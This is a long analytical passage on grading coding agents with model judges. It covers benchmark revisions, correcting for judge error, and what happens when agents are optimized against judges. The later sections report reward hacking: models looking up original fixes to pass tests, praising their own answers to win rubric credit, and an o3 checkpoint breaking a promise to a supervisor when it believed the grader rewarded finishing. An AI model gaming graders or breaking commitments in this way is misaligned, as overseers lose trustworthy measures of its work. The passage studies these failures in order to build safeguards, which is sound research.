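However, these figures are the share of tasks where the judge's favourite among 16 patches passed the hidden tests. If a new judge took ten points off every patch, it would still choose the same patches and get the same result. But a benchmark that passes every patch scoring above 70% would then report a much lower pass rate. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of judge has little effect on picking the best patch, but it doesn't show the same for pass rates. Moon and colleagues' finding that one judge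 accepted nearly twice as many programs as another is a better warning for benchmarks that report pass rates.

#### Revising the rubric

At Google, human raters considered 38% of the patches valid. The judge accepted 42% with the unedited rubrics and 55% with the edited ones, but it agreed with the raters on more individual patches when it used the edited rubrics. The unedited rubrics gave an overall score closer to the raters' because 19 false accepts and 15 false rejects nearly cancelled out. A team that chose the rubrics with the closer overall score would therefore have chosen the ones that agreed with the raters less often.

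Raghavendra and colleagues also scored golden patches against rubrics written by seven models. The patches averaged 0.87 on Claude Opus 4.5's rubrics, 0.82 on Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 0.67 on Qwen3-32B's. If a benchmark switched its rubric writer from Sonnet to Opus, scores for identical code could rise by about four points.

A new model may also fail to produce usable output more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a valid rubric file for 97.8% of tasks, while Qwen3-32B managed 74.6%. In the patch-selection experiments, the researchers gave a score of 0 when the rubric was missing. Another team might drop those tasks and report a higher score, so results should include the number of unusable outputs and the rule for handling them.

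### FrontierCode's versions

FrontierCode went through three versions in five months. Version 1.0, from June 2026, had three nested sets of tasks: Extended (all 150), Main (the hardest 100) and Diamond (the hardest 50). Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on Extended, 34.3% on Main and 13.4% on Diamond.

Cognition also reports two measures. The pass rate is the share of attempts that meet every blocker. The score takes marks off those attempts for failing other criteria, so it can't be higher than the pass rate. On June 30, Cognition (2026) announced that Claude Sonnet 5 had a score of 53.8% and a pass rate of 57.6% on Extended, and warned that coming adjustments might change rankings slightly. Describing a figure only as a "FrontierCode result" therefore leaves the version, set of tasks and measure unclear.

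#### Version 1.1

By July 8, Cognition was using version 1.1. The change Epoch AI describes concerns internet use. Agents may use the internet legitimately, but a run flagged for consulting a source that contains the solution scores zero. If a model does the flagging, it is a second judge, so its version and error rates also matter.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on Main in version 1.0. A month later, *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) listed it at 46.5% on Main in version 1.1, a rise of 12.2 points. The paper's table labels its figures pass rates, which could explain a little of the rise, but pass rates and scores differed by only 3.8 points for Sonnet 5 on Extended. The penalty of giving flagged runs a zero can't be the cause, because it can only lower a score. If version 1.0 restricted internet use more tightly, allowing legitimate use in version 1.1 might have helped the agent.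 Changes to the tasks, criteria, judge or agent set-up could also have raised the score.

Figures changed slightly even within version 1.1. Cognition's model SWE-1.7 was at 42.3% in July and 42.0% in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), published in September. The 0.3-point difference hardly matters, but readers can't tell whether Cognition reran the agent, regraded its patches or corrected an error.

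#### Version 2.0

When Cognition released version 2.0 in October, it published scores for eight models on both versions. The 1.1 scores are for Main.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
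| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |

SWE-2, another of Cognition's own models, fell from third place to sixth. The gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 10.7 points to 27.8. Cognition presents this as an improvement because the benchmark now separates the models more clearly.

Cognition changed the tasks and the criteria at the same time, so the lower scores aren't evidence of a stricter judge. The new tasks come from 55% more repositories and include 43% more blockers. Their reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average, and the codebases are 25% larger. Cognition didn't name the judge model in its original account of the grading, so outsiders can't check whether the model changed too.

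The extra blockers alone could have lowered scores a good deal. Suppose an agent meets every blocker in half of its attempts. If each task had 43% more blockers, all equally hard and independent, the agent would meet them all in 0.5^1.43, or 37%, of its attempts. Real blockers overlap, which would make the drop smaller, but the new ones may be harder.

More blockers also give the same judge more chances to reject a good patch. In the earlier calculation, a judge that wrongly failed 5% of criteria passed 74% of flawless attempts when there were six blockers. With nine, it would pass 63%. The false reject rate for whole patches rises even though the judge is no worse at grading any one criterion.

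Cognition trained SWE-2 from Kimi K3, and both models scored lower in version 2.0 than in version 1.1. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points in version 1.1 and 6.2 in version 2.0, so whatever made version 2.0 hard for SWE-2 probably affected its base model as well. This is some evidence against the explanation that SWE-2 fell because Cognition had tuned it to version 1.1.

#### Revisions that are easier to interpret

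*DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) kept the benchmark's tasks but changed how agents are run and scored, grading their committed code in a clean environment. It also fixed some unreliable tests. Pass rates and the order of the models stayed close to those in the first version. Because the tasks were the same, readers could take this as evidence that the new scoring made little difference.

In January, METR (2026) updated its estimates of the length of tasks AI models can complete, changing both its tasks and its software. It re-estimated many older models under the new system. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, but the trend over time looked somewhat different. Small changes to individual scores can alter a trend if scores for older models mostly shift one way and scores for newer models the other.

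Cognition could separate the causes in a similar way. It could grade the saved version 1.1 patches using version 2.0's judge with version 1.1's criteria, then grade them again with any revised criteria. If the two versions share any tasks, it could also report scores on those tasks alone.

### Correcting for known judge error

A team that has measured its judge's error rates can estimate the share of patches that developers would accept. The true-accept rate is the share of acceptable patches that the judge accepts, and the false-accept rate is the share of unacceptable patches that it accepts. Both use developers' labels as the reference. The judge's observed acceptance rate is a mixture of the two:

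observed = true-accept rate × true rate + false-accept rate × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true rate = (observed − false-accept rate) / (true-accept rate − false-accept rate)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If a judge has a true-accept rate of 0.90 and a false-accept rate of 0.30, and it accepts 60% of an agent's patches, the estimate is:

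(0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 50%

If the team switches to a judge with the same true-accept rate but a false-accept rate of 0.20, the new judge would accept 0.90 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 55% of the same patches. The agent would seem to have lost five points on a leaderboard, but the correction gives (0.55 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), which is again 50%.

Judge error also shrinks the gaps between agents. The observed gap equals the true gap multiplied by the difference between the two rates, so a true gap of 10 points would look like 6 points with the first judge and 7 with the second.

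The same reasoning limits how much a new judge could have widened FrontierCode's spread. Claude Opus 5.5 led SWE-2 by 4.6 points in version 1.1 and by 21.6 in version 2.0. Suppose the scores are acceptance rates, only the judge changed, and each judge had the same error rates for both agents. Then, even if the new judge were perfect, the old judge's true-accept and false-accept rates could have differed by at most about 0.21 (4.6 / 21.6). That would make version 1.1's grading about as weak as Meta's judge for test repairs, which is unlikely for a benchmark that also runs tests. Most of the wider gap must therefore come from the new tasks and criteria, or from a judge whose errors differ between the two agents.

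### When the correction fails

The most serious failure occurs when the judge's error rates differ between agents. In the earlier example of two invented agents, the judge accepted every good patch, but also 10% of agent A's bad patches and 30% of agent B's, so it ranked B first.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' acceptance rate | 40% | 30% |
| Judge's acceptance rate | 46% | 51% |
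| Corrected with the pooled false-accept rate (20.8%) | 32% | 38% |
| Corrected with each agent's own false-accept rate | 40% | 30% |

Correcting both scores with the pooled rate leaves both estimates wrong and the agents in the wrong order. Using a separate rate for each agent fixes the problem but requires enough labelled patches from each. Separate rates are especially important when the judge may favour code from its own model family.

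The correction also becomes unstable when a judge can barely tell good patches from bad. Meta's judge accepted 81% of the patches that engineers found acceptable and 61% of the others. If it accepted 70% of a new batch, the formula would give a true rate of 45%, but if it accepted 60%, the formula would give an impossible −5%. A result below 0% or above 100% means that the sample is too small, the judge is too weak or the error rates don't apply to the new patches, and replacing −5% with zero would hide the problem.

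Error rates can also go out of date. A team might measure them on patches from one generation of agents and apply them to the next, whose mistakes may be harder to spot. The measured false-accept rate would then be too low, and the correction would make the new agents look better than they are. New tasks can also change the error rates, so the rates measured on FrontierCode 1.1 shouldn't be used for version 2.0.

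When tests run before the judge, the team should measure the judge's error rates on patches that passed the tests and correct only the judge's acceptance rate. If 70% of an agent's patches pass the tests and the corrected acceptance rate among those is 50%, the final estimate is 35%.

The formula works only for pass-or-fail verdicts on whole patches. Correcting a weighted score like FrontierCode's would require a statistical model of how the judge's scores relate to the developers'. The formula also can't correct bias in the developers' labels. If the developers who labelled the patches were stricter than the project's other maintainers, the corrected rate will reflect their stricter standard.

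### Changing the judge while keeping the old results useful

The first precaution is to fix the judge's configuration and publish it with every score. The configuration should include the exact model version, reasoning setting, sampling settings, full prompt, rubric version and pass mark. A name such as "GPT-5" is too vague if the provider can update the model behind it. With an open-weight judge, the team can keep a copy and avoid forced changes, although a stronger commercial model may be more accurate.

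The team should also save every patch it grades, along with the repository version and the verdict on each criterion. When it wants to change judges, it can grade the old patches with both. Suppose the old judge accepts 60% of last year's patches, while the new judge accepts 55% of them and 62% of this year's. The published figures would show a gain of two points (60% to 62%), but the gain under the new judge is seven points (55% to 62%).

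Regrading the same patches gives a more precise estimate of the change in scores than grading two separate samples. If both judges grade the same 500 patches, and 10% of them go from accepted to rejected under the new judge while 5% go from rejected to accepted, the net change is −5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −8 to −2. If each judge graded a different 500 patches, the interval would be about −11 to +1. Regrading can also be cheap. Raghavendra and colleagues spent about $0.003 to grade a patch against a finished rubric, so 1,000 gradings would cost about $3, though a judge that reads the whole repository would cost more.

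When the judge changes, the team should regrade every agent on the old leaderboard rather than adjust all the old scores by the average change, because a new judge could lower one agent's score by two points and another's by eight. If the prompt, rubric and tasks are changing as well, the team can introduce the changes one at a time and regrade after each.

#### The anchor set

Regrading shows where two judges disagree but not which one is right. To find that out, the team needs to check every new version of the judge against an anchor set, a collection of patches labeled by developers. The set should contain both acceptable and unacceptable patches from several agents, including plausible ones that passed the tests. As with any test set, nobody should use it to tune the prompt.

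The team runs each new judge on the whole set before replacing the old one. If the new judge agrees with the developers more often than the old one did, and its error rates don't differ more between agents, it is probably worth adopting even though the published scores will change. The team can then rescore the old results with the new judge and show both versions side by side.

Part of the anchor set should stay the same for years, so that the team can compare judges over time. The rest should come from current agents, because a judge that catches the mistakes of 2025 models may miss those of 2026 models. When the team adds patches, it should have the developers relabel a few old ones without seeing the original labels. This checks whether the developers have become stricter, which would change the judge's measured error rates even if the judge stayed the same.

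#### Intervals that include judge error

Benchmarks usually calculate a confidence interval as if the judge made no mistakes. In the example with rates of 0.90 and 0.30, suppose the judge accepted 60% of 500 patches, and the team estimated each error rate from 100 labelled patches. The corrected rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 61%. Treating the error rates as exact would narrow the interval to about 43% to 57%. Even if the team graded an unlimited number of the agent's patches, the interval would be about 41% to 59%, because the error rates would still come from 200 labelled patches.

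Uncertainty about the judge's error rates affects comparisons between agents less. If the rates are the same for both agents, it makes a corrected gap of 10 points uncertain by only about two points either way, on top of the usual sampling error. If the rates differ, each agent needs its own estimate, and the interval around the gap becomes much wider.

The team can calculate these intervals by resampling the data. It draws a random sample of tasks and a random sample of anchor patches, both with replacement, recalculates the corrected score, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. All attempts at a task should stay together, because five attempts at one task provide less information than one attempt at each of five tasks.

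For FrontierCode, Cognition runs each model five times at every reasoning setting and reports the best setting's average. Picking the highest of several noisy averages tends to overstate a model's ability, and it favours models with more settings. If four settings were equally good and each average had a standard error of two points, the highest would be about two points too high on average. Repeating the choice of setting within each resample would make the confidence interval account for that choice, but the reported score would still be too high. Cognition could avoid this by choosing the setting on one group of tasks and reporting the score on another.

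## What happens when agents are optimized against the judge

A judge's measured error rates come from patches that were not optimized to pass it. When a developer uses the judge's verdicts to choose patches, guide revisions or train a model, the agent produces more of the patches the judge accepts, including bad ones it accepts by mistake.

Agents already learn to game tests. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team trained a coding model on test results and monitored its attempts for shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix. The model passed the tests on 68.8% of attempts, averaged across three versions of SWE-bench, but 28.6 percentage points of that came from attempts the monitor flagged. A model trained with a penalty for shortcuts passed only 61.1%, with almost none flagged. A leaderboard based on tests alone would have ranked the first model higher. However, the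 same monitor both penalized and counted shortcuts, so the second model may have learned some that the monitor missed.

Model review can help catch agents that game tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a model judge was highly effective at detecting clear cases, and that held-out tests added little. But the agents in that study weren't being rewarded for getting past the judge.

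### Selection, revision and training

A developer can optimize against a judge in three ways. The first is to generate many patches and keep the one with the highest score, which leaves the agent unchanged. The second is to show the agent the judge's objections and have it revise the patch until the judge approves. The third is to train the agent with reinforcement learning, using the judge's score as the reward, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. If the judge overrates a flawed patch even once during this training, the agent can learn to repeat the flaw.

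Suppose 20% of an agent's patches are mergeable, and the judge accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It accepts 18 mergeable patches and 8 bad ones out of every 100, for a score of 26%. Now suppose the agent keeps trying until the judge accepts a patch, and later that training has raised the acceptance rate for bad patches to 40% without making any more of them mergeable:

| Procedure | Judge's score | Submitted patches that are mergeable |
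|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 26% | 20% |
| Up to 10 attempts | 95% | 66% |
| Attempts until the judge accepts | Nearly 100% | 69% |
| One attempt after training | 50% | 20% |
| Attempts until the judge accepts, after training | Nearly 100% | 36% |

Resampling makes the submitted patches much better, so the judge is useful for choosing which patches to submit. But its score is no longer a usable estimate of quality, because it is nearly 100% whether 69% or 36% of the patches are mergeable.

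The 69% also depends on the agent having the same chance of success on every task. If the agent always succeeds on a fifth of the tasks and always fails on the rest, resampling until the judge accepts a patch will produce a bad patch for every task the agent can't do. The score will still approach 100%, but only 20% of the patches will be mergeable.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a formula for this in mathematical reasoning. If a share α of attempts is correct, and a checker passes a share ε of the wrong ones and a share ρ of all attempts, then the share of passing answers that are wrong is:

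(1 − α)ε / ρ

In the example, this is 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.26, or 31%. On a harder task where only 5% of patches are mergeable, it would be 68%. When human experts in the study rechecked answers that had passed, they found more false passes on problems that had needed more attempts. Model judges underestimated the number of false passes.

### Choosing patches and revising them

Choosing patches by a judge's score has worked fairly well when the goal is to pass hidden tests. Raghavendra and colleagues' judge picked better patches from sets of 16 when it used rubrics written by an agent. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to predict whether an agent's patch would pass, based on the full record of the agent's work. Using this judge to choose among 32 attempts raised one model's resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified from 51.6% to 62.0%, and another's from 67.0% to 74.6%.

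A weaker judge can choose worse patches as the number of attempts grows. Shum and colleagues found that judges trained on more than 20,000 examples generally chose better patches from larger pools, but some trained on fewer than 5,000 chose worse ones. They explain that a larger pool is more likely to include a kind of attempt unfamiliar to the judge, and that a single bad patch will be selected if the judge mistakenly scores it highest.

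Selecting for quality can also reduce correctness. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, a ranker that gave weight to a static analyser's findings picked the best of several samples of generated code. With two Gemma models, drawing more samples kept reducing maintainability issues, but the chosen programs passed fewer of the hidden tests in HumanEval+.

Similarly, when models revised their code to fix the maintainability issues the analyser had found, they removed more than 60% of them, but a separate model judge gave the code lower scores. On HumanEval+, correctness fell by as much as 9.9 points. HumanEval+ is probably contaminated, and some of that loss may be specific to it, since no method changed correctness by more than the margin of error on contests held after the models were trained. The review also cites a user study of another tool, CORE, in which human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions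 that had satisfied a static analyser.

The agents in these cases were optimized against an analyser, not a model judge. A judge can give more useful feedback, as *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) found when it used a model judge's evidence to generate new candidates and then chose again. This did better than choosing from the original candidates in nine of 16 settings, equally well in four and worse in three. On programming problems where all five original answers were wrong, it found a correct one 15% of the time with one model and 3% with another. The procedure adds a limited number of candidates and then stops, so it leaves less opportunity for gaming than a loop that runs until the judge approves.

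### Training on a judge's scores

In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied what happens when a model is optimized against a learned reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. As optimization continued, the reward model's score kept rising, but the score from a separate "gold" model rose at first and then fell, an effect they called overoptimization.

Reward hacking can still occur when a judge uses a rubric, even though rubrics replace one overall score with specific criteria to make rewards harder to game. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains this by treating a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. In this model, reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias term while true quality stalls or falls.

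In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this on medical and science questions. They trained a small Qwen model with rubric scores from either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three newer models from different companies graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but their grades were never used as rewards. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge were rejected by all three of the other judges.

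| Training judge and subject | Agreement with held-out judges before training | New credits rejected by all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92% | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92% | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

On HealthBench, the medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of the medical criteria, so an ordinary validation would have missed how exploitable it was.

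About a third of the wrong credits came from giving full credit when only one of a criterion's two requirements was met. This is another reason to give each criterion only one requirement.

Even when the judge applied the rubric well, the rubric could reward the wrong things. For the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the three held-out judges preferred its answers on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.1 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. A code rubric that mostly asks for tests, documentation and handling of extra cases could reward bloated patches in the same way.

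*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger gap between rewarded and unrewarded scores in medical consultations. Training raised the score for covering required content by 5 points, while a score for appropriateness, which was not part of the reward, fell by 28 points. This happened in every training run and with both model sizes. The study attributes this to adding up criteria, which lets an answer make up for a serious fault by covering more content. Blockers address the same weakness in code rubrics, although an agent can also learn to fool the judge on a blocker.

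Trained models can also learn to praise their own work. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), answers gained rubric credit by claiming to be correct, similar to how a comment declaring code correct can sway a judge evaluating that code. Late in one training run, the judge gave full marks to all eight answers for 41% of the prompts, so the rubric scores no longer separated those answers.

*The Verification Horizon* gives the clearest example from code. The Qwen Team trained a model to build web pages, with rewards from judges that looked at screenshots and, in some cases, the source code. The model learned to write longer and longer styling and script code, which raised its scores. The team also tried a judge that operated the page in a browser and graded what happened. With that judge, code length stayed stable and the model did better on test tasks.

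In validation, the rubric-based judge that used screenshots and source code had ranked eight models much as people did, with a correlation of 0.81 to 0.91, but it had agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Training relies on individual scores, so ranking models well isn't enough to make a judge suitable for training.

### When the model learns what its grader wants

In most of these experiments, a model could have learned a rewarded habit without any belief that it was being graded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning also makes a model act on its beliefs about the grader. The study used four checkpoints (saved versions) from one training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

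The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and users who preferred explicit loops. For the other, they reversed the preferences. Both copies then did ordinary coding tasks whose prompts mentioned neither preference. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies wrote comprehensions:

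gap = rate when the grader wants them − rate when users want them

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. The published figures use log-odds, which makes habits of different frequency comparable. The researchers repeated the experiment with quotation marks and error handling, and with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law in place of users. These coding habits are matters of style with no correct answer, so following the grader didn't improve the code.

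The later checkpoints sided with the grader more than the earliest did, on average across 14 coding evaluations. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on short Python tasks but smaller and less certain on more realistic agentic coding tasks.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing and leadership wanted honesty, and 9% when they said the reverse. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

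This evidence comes from a single training run of an older model with implanted beliefs. The method may also be biased towards the grader. When the researchers tested it on a model they had trained to please users, that model showed a slight preference for the grader on three of four evaluations, which they attribute to its weak training. The experiment didn't compare kinds of grader, so it can't show whether a quality judge encourages this behaviour more than tests do.

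Still, the result matters for judging code because the preferences were about style. An agent that believes graders like comprehensions may write them even in a project that prefers explicit loops. A judge that also favors comprehensions would reward this, and so would a second judge with the same preference.

### Evidence that judges improve training

Judge rewards have also produced better code by independent measures, usually in combination with tests. Shum and colleagues trained a coding model with a reward that depended on the test result and on their judge's score, *s*, which lies between 0 and 1:

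- 1 + *s* if the patch passed the tests
- *s* if it failed
- *s* − 0.5 if the agent didn't finish.

The judge could therefore never raise a failing patch above a passing one. The model trained on both tests and the judge resolved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for a model trained on tests alone, and led it by 1.5 to 2.5 points on four other benchmarks. A model trained on the judge alone improved faster at first but finished with a weaker result.

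Two early versions of the judge improved patch selection almost equally, by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but training went smoothly with one and collapsed with the other. The judge that led to the collapse was worse at separating passing from failing patches, and its scores were poorly calibrated, so they didn't match the actual chance of passing. In the final comparison, a model trained on a poorly calibrated judge did 8 to 15 points worse on the four other benchmarks than one trained on tests alone. Before using a judge's scores as rewards, developers should therefore check them across all kinds of patches, as well as checking the judge's ability to pick the best one.

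*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to choose training examples. At each step of a task, or every few steps, the judge compared several possible continuations against a rubric about working methods, such as running tests and avoiding repeated errors. Only attempts whose final patch passed the tests went into the training data. The resulting models resolved 39.3% to 42.6% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.6% when tests alone selected the data. The judge saw the golden patch, which an ordinary reviewer wouldn't have. The data came from a single round of selection, so the agent had no chance to adapt to the judge.

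*Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that rubric rewards performed nearly as well as verifiable rewards on mathematics and increased the share of completed patches on SWE-bench by 17.5% over the baseline. But a patch counted as completed if it wasn't empty and ran without an error, so the increase doesn't show that more patches were mergeable. The study also reports the best result reached during training, which would hide any later decline.

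The best evidence from human evaluation comes from the Qwen Team, which used its browser-based judge to pick the best of four outputs as training examples. The model's score on a human evaluation of web development rose from 78 to 84.

Cognition's SWE-2 offers less direct evidence. It scored 5.8 points higher than its base model on FrontierCode 1.1, 4.5 points higher on DeepSWE, which has no model judge, and 5.8 points higher on Terminal-Bench 4. If SWE-2 had mainly learned what FrontierCode's judge rewards, its gains on the other two benchmarks would probably have been smaller.

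Combining tests with a judge makes gaming harder because a bad patch has to get past both. Suppose the project in the worked example adds tests that every mergeable patch passes and three-quarters of the bad ones fail. Out of 100 patches, 20 mergeable and 20 bad ones then reach the judge. If training has raised the judge's acceptance rate for bad patches to 40%, it accepts 18 mergeable patches and 8 bad ones. The tests therefore bring the mergeable share of accepted patches back up from 36% to 69%. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because bad patches that pass tests tend to be more convincing, and further training can favour bad patches that pass both.

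None of these studies trained an agent on a rubric for design and maintainability and then asked maintainers whether they would merge its patches. The strongest gains were in correctness or working web pages, where running the code can expose a judge's mistakes.

### Safeguards

#### Judges and criteria kept out of training

A developer can track whether a model is gaming its training judge by having a second judge grade the same outputs throughout training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps with a stronger judge from another model family, on tasks unlike those used in training. It records the second judge's score, the gap between the two judges' scores, and the share of criteria that only the training judge considers met. A constant gap could just mean one judge is stricter. If the training judge's score rises while the second judge's score falls, the model is probably gaming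 the training judge.

The second judge should come from a different model family from the training judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family as the training judge detected the decline but understated it. Some of the second judge's checks should leave out the rubric or use different criteria, because a judge using the same rubric can't detect what the rubric omits. Even then, judges from different families may share blind spots. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak and strong training judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many.

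A held-out judge also loses its value if the developer keeps using it to decide which checkpoint to release, because the released checkpoint is then selected for its score from that judge. The final evaluation needs a judge that wasn't used in those decisions.

#### Checks that run the code

Builds, tests and interaction with the running program limit how far an agent can get by producing work that only looks good. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that a mechanical rejection should override a model's approval, and never the reverse. In an early prototype, one model rewrote the instructions of a code-quality judge to try to bring its ratings closer to people's, but ended up deleting the instructions. The judge then returned no ratings, and the system recorded 3 out of 5 for everything. That score happened to be closer to the human average, so the measured error fell from 0.96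 to 0.92 and the system adopted the empty instructions. A simple check that the output contained ratings would have prevented this.

When a criterion can't be checked by running code, an evaluation can require the judge to quote the lines that satisfy it, as *OPD Before RL* did when it regraded answers. This makes an unsupported claim of correctness less likely to earn credit, though the judge may still misunderstand the code it quotes. Raghavendra and colleagues hid the agent's reasoning and tool records from the judge, partly to stop the agent from influencing the verdict.

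#### Human audits of accepted patches

Developers should regularly review a random sample of the patches the judge accepted, along with some of the highest-scoring ones. They can use the random sample to estimate how many accepted patches are really mergeable, and the highest-scoring ones are a good place to look for new forms of gaming.

In the worked example, 50 accepted patches from before training and 50 from after would be enough to detect the fall from 69% mergeable to 36%. Detecting a fall to 60% would take about 440 from each, so audits on a normal budget will catch only large declines. Developers can use that budget better by auditing more when the two judges' verdicts start to differ or when patches suddenly get longer.

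#### Private tasks and changing judges

Keeping tasks and rubrics private stops an agent from memorising the answers or training on the exact criteria, but the agent can still learn general features that many judges reward. A developer who tests dozens of checkpoints on a private benchmark and releases the best one is also optimizing against it, even without seeing the tasks. Developers should therefore report how many versions they tested, how many patches the agent generated per task, and whether they used a similar judge in training.

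Trying to exploit a rubric before release, as FrontierCode does, finds only the loopholes that people and current agents can think of. The Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve. After each stage of training, it had a reviewing agent look for new shortcuts and added any it found to the monitor. Cognition likewise repeatedly used earlier checkpoints of SWE-2 to make its training checks harder to exploit.

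Scores can't be compared if the judge keeps changing, so the developer needs separate judges for training and evaluation. The developer can change the training judge whenever someone finds a new exploit, but should rarely change the evaluation judge and should keep its verdicts out of training.
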